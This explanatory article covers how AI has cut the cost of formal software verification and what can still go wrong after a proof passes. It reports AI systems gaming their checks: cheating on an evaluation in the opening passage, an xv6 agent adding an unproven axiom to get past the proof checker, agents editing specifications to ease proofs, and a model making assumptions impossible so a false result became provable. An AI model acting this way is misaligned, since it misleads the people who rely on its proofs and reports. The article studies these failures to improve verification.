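An evaluator who looked only at the test results would have estimated a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the one METR's standard method gave. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It may also have missed some cheating, which would count as success in all three rows. The model had something to gain from finding the answers in this evaluation, so it may cheat at a different rate in everyday programming. But agents doing automated AI research have a similar incentive, because that work consists largely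 of giving them a score to improve.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A reviewer that finds more bugs creates more work for whoever has to confirm and fix them. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the figures for those projects as of May 22, 2026:

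| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates of any severity, according to the model | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed (mostly by outside security firms) | 1,752 |
| Assessed and confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Assessed and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

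The model's precision was high, since 90.6% of the assessed candidates were real flaws, but people agreed with its severity rating only 62.4% of the time. Its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. After weeks of work, people had assessed 28% of the serious candidates, and maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Those 530 include some that Anthropic reported without assessing them first, at the maintainers' request, so the rows don't form a single sequence.

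The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), responding to the low number of patches in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have installed the patches would help attackers. It adds that the count came early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw and probably missed some patches. But it agrees that part of the delay is real. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

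Most of these maintainers are volunteers fixing flaws that an outsider found. Organizations working on their own code were much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model found in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An AI company checking its own code similarly has paid engineers who know the system and AI agents that can write the fixes, but those fixes are new code that also needs checking.

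## How far has AI cut the cost of proofs?

AI has reduced the human effort behind formal proofs, probably by a factor of more than ten in the clearest case. People still have to decide what to prove and, for large systems, how to divide up the work. Proofs that need little human effort would cover the inputs that tests miss, and a proof checker does not tend to overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

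The broadest evidence comes from a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification startup. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, mostly without anyone having to write a specification from scratch.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

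The team took its specifications from existing fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. Each library already has one or more entry points, which are short programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to part of the library, such as the function that reads an image file.

Such a test already contains most of a specification, because the program should never crash, whatever bytes it receives. A fuzzer checks this for the inputs it happens to try. The team turned it into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size:

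for every input shorter than 64 MiB, the program exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "exits normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks the programmer wrote into the code). The 64 MiB input limit is about 67 million bytes, so the number of possible inputs has about 160 million digits. No fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

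The team then compiled each entry point, with the library code it uses, into a program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. A formal model describes how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. Claude wrote a proof about what the compiled instructions do, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked it.

Proofs about compiled code are more tedious than proofs about C, but they don't require trusting the compiler. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that this approach also works for programs in any language, including hand-written machine code.

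### When a proof gets stuck

The absolute-value proof described earlier got stuck because of a bug, but a proof can also get stuck on correct code. Suppose a program looks for the closing quotation mark in a piece of text, stored in a buffer of `n` bytes:

```
while (buf[i] != '"') i++;
```

The proof has to show that `i` is less than `n` before each read, since otherwise the program would read past the end of the buffer. But `i` grows by one on every pass, and nothing in this line keeps it below `n`. The proof can't proceed, for one of two possible reasons.

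The proof may be missing an argument. Perhaps earlier code always puts a quotation mark at the end of the buffer. Claude could then add the invariant that a quotation mark lies somewhere between position `i` and the end. If the byte at `i` is not a quotation mark, one must come later, so the invariant still holds after `i` increases by one. The invariant also implies that `i` is less than `n`, so the proof can continue.

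The program may instead have a bug. If no earlier code guarantees a quotation mark, an input without one will make the program read memory that it shouldn't. The failed step then shows what a bad input looks like. Claude can fix the bug by stopping the loop when `i` reaches `n`, then recompile the program and continue the proof.

In the study, Claude patched bugs like this as it found them, then proved the corrected programs. Its first guess about why a proof was stuck didn't have to be right, because Rocq would reject an invariant that did not hold, and running the program on a suspicious input could show whether a supposed bug was real. But a proof of a patched program doesn't cover the version people already use, which stays vulnerable until its maintainers adopt the patch and users install it.

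### What Claude proved

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, about two per library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports a billion lines for the same project, but the smaller total fits better with the sizes of individual proofs.

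Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some years old. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The researchers planted seven more bugs, and random testing missed five. A proof attempt has an advantage with such bugs because it does not depend on trying the right input. If any input within the limit can crash the program, the theorem is false and cannot be proved.

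The 239 entry points are only the ones Claude proved. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the count is not a success rate.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. The announcement names 15 authors. If all of them had worked full time for four weeks, that would be 300 person-days, or about one and a quarter days per entry point. This estimate is rough because some may have worked part time, and others may have spent months beforehand building the tools. But 300 person-days is far less than the person-years each verified system used to need.

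The theorem is also much weaker than the one about seL4. It proves that a program never crashes, which can be true of a program that reads the number 12 as 21, or one that ignores its input and exits at once. To prove functional correctness, someone would first have to define the right output for every input. The exact strength of each theorem depends on the fuzz test behind it, because some tests contain assertions about the results, which the theorem then covers too.

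Proving that a program cannot crash still takes substantial work, because the proof must account for every buffer and pointer. Such a proof also rules out many of the bugs that attackers exploit. For a library that reads untrusted files, the absence of crashes may be the most valuable property to prove first.

### Why the proofs are so long

For one entry point in cJSON, a small library that reads the common data format JSON, Claude needed 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of code, or about 1,600 to 1. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives a ratio of 23 to 1 for seL4, using the full 200,000 lines of proof. Claude's proof therefore took about 70 times as many lines per line of code, though people did far less work.

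Part of the difference arises because the seL4 proof was about C code, while Claude's proofs are about compiled programs, which also contain parts of the standard C library. OpenNET gives an example of a program with 18,000 instructions whose proof is about 600,000 lines long. That is about 33 lines per instruction, not so far from seL4's 23 lines per line of C.

AI agents also have less reason to keep proofs short. Human proof engineers save effort by using powerful commands that search for a chain of steps. The agents in another project, described below, often spelled out every step because the computer could check these longer proofs faster. Nobody has to type or read them, so their length matters mainly for storage and checking time.

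Some very long AI proofs are much longer than they need to be. The first version of the Riemann hypothesis proof, for example, had 17 million lines, and the version released a few days later had 76,000, about 220 times fewer. The original length was therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the theorem needs. Proofs about machine code may not shrink nearly as much, since they are long partly because they have to cover so many instructions.

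### A kernel in 102 days

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified its kernel with many Claude Code agents working in parallel (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The project took 102 days from "the bare idea", including the time to build a new proof framework.

One of their theorems is that if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print to the screen only `hello world` or one of a few permitted error messages. To prove this, the agents had to cover the kernel, the command shell and the `echo` program, on up to eight processor cores and across power failures. They worked from the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of RISC-V hardware.

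This goes further than the original seL4 proof, which assumed the compiler, assembly code and start-up code were correct, but it is weaker in other ways. The theorem limits what xv6 can print but does not guarantee that it will ever print anything, whereas the seL4 team proved that every kernel call returns. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did not prove that one program cannot leak data to another.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
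| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Human effort, including tools | About 20 person-years | At most 204 person-days, if only the two authors worked on it |
| Effort per line of code | Half a day | About 15 minutes |

The xv6 proof has about ten times as many lines of proof per line of code, but each line of proof took about 170 times less human effort. The human effort per line of code therefore fell by a factor of about 16.

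Verifying code still takes much more work than writing it. At the xv6 rate, a million-line program would take about 140 person-years to verify. That is a tenth of the earlier straight-line estimate based on seL4, with the same caveats, but far too slow for a project like Bun's 11-day rewrite.

The agents' difficulties suggest that the growth of proof effort with program size is still a problem. When they first tried to verify the file system, they wrote specifications that described the contents of individual disk blocks, which became too long and fragile for them to finish. They completed the proofs after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce the simpler ideas of a file, a directory and a tree of directories. Without such abstractions, modular design does not reduce the effort of a proof.

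The agents were generally poor at inventing such abstractions. They also struggled to decide which part of the kernel should control which shared data. When the goal was unclear, an agent would sometimes add lemmas and cases for days without making progress. The usual remedy was to discard the work and restart with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each.

The researchers also had some success having agents review each other's plans. One agent spent about two days revising a design for part of the disk system that kept failing. Two other agents then reviewed its design documents, and the three exchanged about ten versions within a few hours. The first agent finished the proof about two hours later.

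The two researchers are experts in operating systems, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. So the experiment shows that two specialists can now do what once took a large team years, but not that a typical programmer could.

The proof work also exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in its `grep` program. In one kernel bug, a command to stop process number 0 marked an unused slot in the process table, so the next program to use that slot would die as soon as it started.

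### The cost in tokens and dollars

Spending on computing has replaced some of the human effort. The clearest figures come from Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used about six billion output tokens over 11 days. Anthropic says it used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens. At that public price, the output would cost about $300,000, not counting the text the agents read or the computers that ran Lean.

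Kevin Buzzard received £1 million to work on a human-led version over five years, and he has wondered whether Anthropic spent more. Based on these numbers, it probably spent less, at least on the successful run. But AI reduced the time much more than the cost, and time may matter more for keeping up with AI-written code.

The proof has 13 million lines, so each line cost about 460 output tokens, or 2.3 cents. If the cJSON proof cost the same per line, its 630,000 lines would cost about $14,500, or $37 per line of cJSON code. The seL4 team's figure was $362 per line of code, but for a much stronger property. The whole Anthropic and Theorem project would cost about $4 million, or $17,000 per entry point.

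These figures are illustrations, not records of what the project spent. Proofs about machine code are repetitive, so Claude may have produced many lines with few tokens, which would lower the cost. Failed attempts could have raised it. But if the figures are roughly right, proving even a weak property of one small library costs too much for a company to do it for every script.

Better organization can reduce the waste. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. They used the map to choose what to prove next, and could search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse.

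Prove2Me also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ended up doing the same for xv6, because agents that could edit both sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier. Separating the two also lets many agents work at once, since each can rely on a theorem's statement before another agent has proved it.

A smaller experiment suggests that useful proofs don't always need a large budget. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

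### Proving that programs give the right answers

AI has also proved stronger properties than the absence of crashes. At the Lean Focused Research Organization, Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes how the AI wrote a readable version in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it and then proved properties of it. The main theorem, in simplified notation, is

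decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB. In other words, a user who compresses a file and then decompresses it always gets the original file back.

The size limit comes from a counter, known as "fuel", that Claude added to some procedures to limit how many steps they can take, and not from compression itself. Claude chose a limit large enough to finish the proof. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit. The theorem also does not guarantee that the compressed data is smaller than the original, so a program that stored the data unchanged in the right format would satisfy it.

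This proof covers a new program in Lean, not the C code that most people run. The Anthropic and Theorem study also dealt with existing code. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the format's published standard.

In the same study, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Python has no complete official formal specification, so the description might have been wrong. To check it, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

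Google DeepMind has proved some of the most demanding properties so far. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified parts of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property was forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read past messages. Earlier researchers had proved such properties about mathematical descriptions of security protocols. The DeepMind team connected them to the unmodified machine code of a widely used implementation.

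People guided one agent in writing the specifications, and a team of other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust.

At the careful reading rate of 200 lines an hour used earlier, 6.5 million lines would take 32,500 hours to read, or about 16 years of full-time work. The 26,000 trusted lines would take 130 hours. Specifications may well take longer to read than ordinary code, but a few people could still read the trusted lines within weeks.

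### From short exercises to whole programs

The vericoding benchmark, released in September 2025, tests whether AI models can write both a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. It has more than 12,000 tasks, most of them small. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Much of the difference is probably because Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the proof, while Lean usually needs more of the steps spelled out.

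On a related test in Dafny, where the program was provided and only the proof was missing, the best success rate had already risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found it surprisingly good at individual proof steps, but it still needed a human expert as a "project manager". By autumn 2026, agents were also managing many of the steps. In the xv6 project, a highly capable model such as Claude Fable directed the work on large changes, and less capable models (Opus and Sonnet) proved individual results.

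A success rate on small tasks is a poor predictor of success on such projects. An agent that proves 96% of isolated functions correct may still fail on a large system if it chooses the wrong invariant, because that mistake affects hundreds of proofs. The xv6 agents struggled most with this kind of design decision.

The choice of computer also makes a large difference. Leip describes a project by two security companies to verify programs for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, with glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use. Even a simple program has to run glibc's start-up code, which calls a function to compare two pieces of text. The version that glibc uses on the test machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. In musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, the RISC-V version of this function has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

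The x86 project started in mid-September 2026 and had its first proof of a complete program by the end of October. So the added complexity did not stop the work, but costs measured on RISC-V are probably lower than they would be for most programs people run.

### The economic case for cheap proofs

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Most companies avoided it, he argued, because the bugs cost them less than the proofs would. A proof is worth buying if

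B > S + P

where B is the expected cost of the bugs it would prevent, S is the cost of the specification and P is the cost of the proof.

For example, suppose a program's bugs would cost $100,000, a specification costs $20,000 and a proof costs $500,000. Verifying the program would cost more than the bugs. If AI cuts the cost of the proof by a factor of 16, as in the comparison between seL4 and xv6, the proof costs about $31,000 and the total falls to about $51,000, so verification is worth buying. The specification is then 39% of the total, up from 4%, so even a free proof would save only another $31,000.

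This calculation assumes that the company pays for its own bugs, but Kleppmann notes that users often bear the cost instead. If the company would lose only $30,000 of the $100,000, it would still skip the proof, although its users would be better off with one. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Kleppmann also argued that AI is unusually well suited to this work because its mistakes do little harm. If a model invents a false argument, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. This has mostly held up, and it explains how a team can accept 180 million lines of proof without reading them. But agents sometimes look for a way around the checker. An xv6 agent could not prove that one function was correct because the function had a bug that the agent had not noticed. The agent changed the code and added the missing claim as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof.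 The project's automatic build lists every axiom that the main theorem depends on, so people can catch this.

The prediction that specifications would become the hard part has also held up. In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus wrote in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck had moved to specification, modeling and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the xv6 project supports their claim. Its agents could finish most proofs once the goals were clear, while changing the specifications was the slowest part. Each revision took about an hour to try, and the problems appeared one at a time.

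Repairing proofs after ordinary code changes has become much easier. In seL4, re-verifying even small optimizations took two or three days. Every change to xv6 altered the compiled program, often by moving functions to new addresses, which broke proofs throughout the project. Each time, an agent repaired them all within several hours. That would be fast enough for software that changes every few days, but not for a codebase that accepts new code every few minutes, unless changes were verified in batches.

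It is less clear that formal verification has become mainstream. Keles, who had been more doubtful than Kleppmann about proof as a replacement for testing, now thinks it has, citing the number of new startups and interest from the heads of several coding tools. Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a few short prompts to have Claude describe one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean. According to Tolmach and Klaus, this led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs and timing errors. The work was useful for finding bugs, but it does not establish that the software is correct. Many more people are using these tools, but that does not mean most of their code has been proved correct.

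De Moura argues, more ambitiously, that proof will speed up development. A company might spend months testing software for a new chip. If an AI could write the software and prove it correct in one pass, de Moura argues, those months would shrink to hours. Verified parts should also be easier to combine, because each comes with an exact statement of what it does and what it needs.

He also suggests a way to make specifications easier. An engineer and an AI can write a slow program that is obviously correct and use it as the specification. The AI can then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same answer. For sorting, the slow program might repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number, while the fast version might use a much more complicated algorithm.

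The 2026 projects support the part of this argument about combining verified pieces. The xv6 kernel's functions each have their own proof, and separate files check that every function provides what its callers rely on. But de Moura's larger claim depends on AI being able to "generate verified software as easily as unverified software", and AI is still far from that. AI agents wrote the C compiler he cites, which has no proof, at about 7,000 lines a day. The xv6 project verified 6,657 lines in 102 days, or about 65 lines a day.

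## What can still be wrong after a proof passes?

A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The program can still misbehave if the theorem leaves out something its users need, if the definitions describe the program or the machine incorrectly, if unproved code around the program fails, or if the proof checker has a bug. These problems matter more now that an AI agent may write the program, the specification and the proof, with nobody reading any of them closely.

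### A sorting function that returns nothing

In Heiser's sorting example, each missing condition let a wrong program through. Suppose the specification has only the condition about order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

An agent could meet this condition with a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition holds and the proof takes one step. A proof checker would be right to accept it. Such a proof is called vacuous because its specification requires little or nothing of the program.

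Now add Heiser's final condition, that each number appears equally often in both lists:

for every number v, count(v, output) = count(v, input)

The empty-list function now fails. For the input [3], 3 appears once in the input and zero times in the output, so the proof would have to show that 0 = 1. The agent has to write a function that sorts, such as insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place in a sorted list.

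The proof also takes more reasoning than the first one, which didn't refer to the input at all. It has to show that inserting x into an ordered list keeps the list in order, raises the count of x by one, and changes no other count. The counts match at the start, when both lists are empty. If they match after the first k numbers, they still match after the next one, because both lists gain exactly one x. They therefore match for a list of any length.

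The two conditions allow only one output when sorting plain numbers, but when sorting customer records by surname, they allow two people called Smith to come out in either order. This matters if another program relies on the original order. The conditions also don't limit running time, so a function that took a week would satisfy them.

One ordinary test, such as sorting [3, 1, 2], would have exposed the empty-list function. People can similarly test a specification by checking that it accepts a known right answer and rejects some wrong ones. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* introduces Coins, a framework that does something similar in Rocq. It applies each specification to trusted test cases, which turns a general statement into concrete ones that are easier to prove.

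### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

A specification can also assume too much. Theorems about programs often have the form "if the input meets condition P, the output meets condition Q". If no input can meet P, the theorem is true whatever Q is.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark in which an AI model had to translate a deliberately wrong piece of arithmetic into Lean. The wrong step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. Every specially trained model tested on the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

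Tools can detect impossible assumptions. *KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes specifications for Rust code, adds an always-false condition to what the verifier must prove and runs it again. The new proof can pass only if the assumptions contradict each other. This method would not catch the empty-list function, because its specification makes no impossible assumptions. The new proof would fail, and the tool would count the specification as sound. Catching a condition that is too weak requires some knowledge of what the program is for.

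### How often "verified" means very little

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written code passes a verifier without a proof that it gives the right answers. The study separately asked whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof referred to a separate specification, and whether that specification captured what the user wanted. It used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout, with ten attempts at each problem in five sets of short programming problems.

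They first rebuilt an existing system in which the model writes a program in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, and a compiler translates it into Python. The table gives the results on three sets of problems. A postcondition states what must be true when the program finishes.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
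| Share that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, share with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those accepted, share whose postcondition uses a definition from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so the verifier could confirm, for example, that a program would finish, but not that its answer would be right. Most of the programs were right, or nearly so. On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts passed the basic tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set. But confidence in the answers came from these tests, and verification added little to it.

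The 1.9% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The check looks for a named definition, so it fails a good postcondition that the model writes out in full and passes a named condition that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not make a proof vacuous. The original system's example prompt also had no postcondition, and the model probably copied its style. The 5.3% figure is a safer measure of how little the verifier had to prove.

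The researchers then tested their own system, VCG, which writes the specification separately and rejects any proof that does not refer to it. On two sets of Rust problems, VCG fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts and 1,545 of 6,870, but 11.5% and 14.8% of these verified programs, respectively, failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures.

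The larger set included 1,316 programs that VCG had verified and that had passed the tests. Only 40.7% of their specifications passed a group of checks, which included whether the specification accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Many of the rest were probably faulty, even though the programs happened to be right. A faulty specification can do harm later, when an agent rewrites the program and relies on the same specification to catch mistakes.

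These were short exercises with one model, so the rates do not apply to a project like xv6, where two experts controlled the specifications. They are more relevant to a company that lets agents write everything and reports only the share of code that passed the verifier.

### Proofs about a description of the program

When an agent rewrites a program in Lean and proves something about the new version, the proof is about the agent's interpretation of the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

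Smaller differences are harder to spot. An AI-written description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes when new ones arrived, whereas the real code overwrites them. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

Mathematicians have a similar problem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem holds anyway, because the Lean proof stands by itself, but the written argument may still be wrong. This distinction matters more for software, because people run the original program and not the description.

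One remedy is differential testing of the description against the real program. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) builds on a related method that grades specifications against records of what the running system did. Another is to prove theorems about the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Keles points out that such proofs still depend on models of the processor and the operating system.

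### Attempts to break verified software

Some of the best evidence on how much proof helps comes from people who attacked verified systems. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they found more than 325 new bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

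CompCert, the verified compiler mentioned earlier, did much better. In about six years of processor time spent on testing, the researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the part that its developers had proved correct. They did find some in the part that reads the C source, which had no proof at the time, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of it. The researchers also found that CompCert could produce instructions for the PowerPC processor containing numbers too large to fit. The formal model of the processor did not include the size limit, so the proof could not rule this out.

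In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues similarly studied three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about the network, files or operating system. But they found no mistakes in the communication protocols that the teams had proved correct, which are notoriously hard to get right.

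A recent attack on AI-written verified code had a similar outcome. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes having a Claude agent test the Lean version of zlib for a weekend, using a fuzzer and several memory-error detectors. In over 105 million runs, the agent found no memory flaws in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses, and a way to disable the program through its unverified archive reader.

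In all these cases the proofs worked as intended, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a fairly small area. Testing is more efficient as a result, because testers can focus on that area. But an attacker needs only one bug, and a buffer overflow in the runtime may be just as useful to them as one in the compression code.

Proof may also leave many of the defects that annoy customers most. In Jones's averages, coding mistakes made up only 12% of the defects in delivered software. If a specification repeated all the mistakes in the requirements and design, perfect proofs of the code would remove only that 12%. In practice, writing a precise specification exposes many design mistakes too. Most of the 460 bugs the seL4 team counted were in the design or specification, not the C code. An AI that writes the specification to match whatever the code does would lose much of this benefit.

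### A bug in Lean's kernel

Proof checkers are also programs, so they can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

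The bug concerned definitions of data types built from other types. For some of these definitions, the kernel generates an extra type. If the new definition never used one of its parameters, the extra type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. By supplying something invalid, a person or an AI could make the kernel accept a proof of "false". In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so the same trick could "prove" any theorem.

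This was unlikely to happen by accident, because the part of Lean that people normally use checks the definition first and would have caught the mistake. The author had to send the definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example on July 28, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after that report.

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the week-old version used in the test had a different one. The disproof contained an expression that the official kernel never checked and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

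Independent checkers still help, because the disproof needed a separate bug in each one and stopped working once either bug was fixed. But the earlier formula for combining independent checks applies only to accidental errors. An AI trying to get a false proof past both checkers will search for one that both accept. Copying code also reduces independence. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had based that part on the official version.

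Lean's developers have since added more checkers. De Moura reports that Claude wrote one called con-leche under heavy human supervision and proved that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, which is somewhat circular, though a kernel bug would matter only if the proof happened to rely on it. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche go wrong, so the team made a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same checking method. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to have the same bug. The Lean Kernel Arena also tests checkers publicly, ranking them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

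AI is now finding such bugs regularly. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026), and AI testing exposed three more that the developers fixed in a September release. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short fake proof that exploited a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean handles text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

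*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes a bet between two people on whether an AI will use such a bug to pass off a false result. The flawed AI-written proof would have to pass Lean's recommended checks and survive 48 hours of expert attention. The one betting that it will happen argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that proving theorems is an obvious task to train them on. For software, a wrong specification still seems a much more likely cause of trouble, since it requires no kernel bug and can happen by accident.

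### Four questions about AI-written Lean

Kevin Buzzard recommends on the Xena blog that people ask four questions before believing a claim because "Lean checked it":

- Does the formal statement match the claim?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the accepted axioms?
- Does a second checker agree?

A computer can answer all of these questions except the one about the statement. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

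Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* uses seven tiny Lean files to show which checks catch which tricks. One file is an honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and the other six are misleading. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six, and rechecking the stored proof exposed another. The remaining three passed every automatic check. One of them proved that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with only one number, so all numbers are equal. Another changed the meaning of the plus sign. Only someone who read the statement and its definitions would notice these tricks.

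*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six checkers accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved. A second checker would not have revealed any of these problems, which have since been fixed.

### The objection from 1979

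Long before AI wrote proofs, some computer scientists doubted that proofs of programs deserved much trust. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, discussed it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, which gives people many chances to notice a mistake. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so hardly anyone would check them this way. In the 1979 abstract, they add that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are complex.

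Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social activity but argued that formal verification doesn't conflict with it and should make the collaboration easier. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, so they need another source of assurance, and that AI also makes verification easier. It matters less that nobody reads a proof if nobody is going to read the code either.

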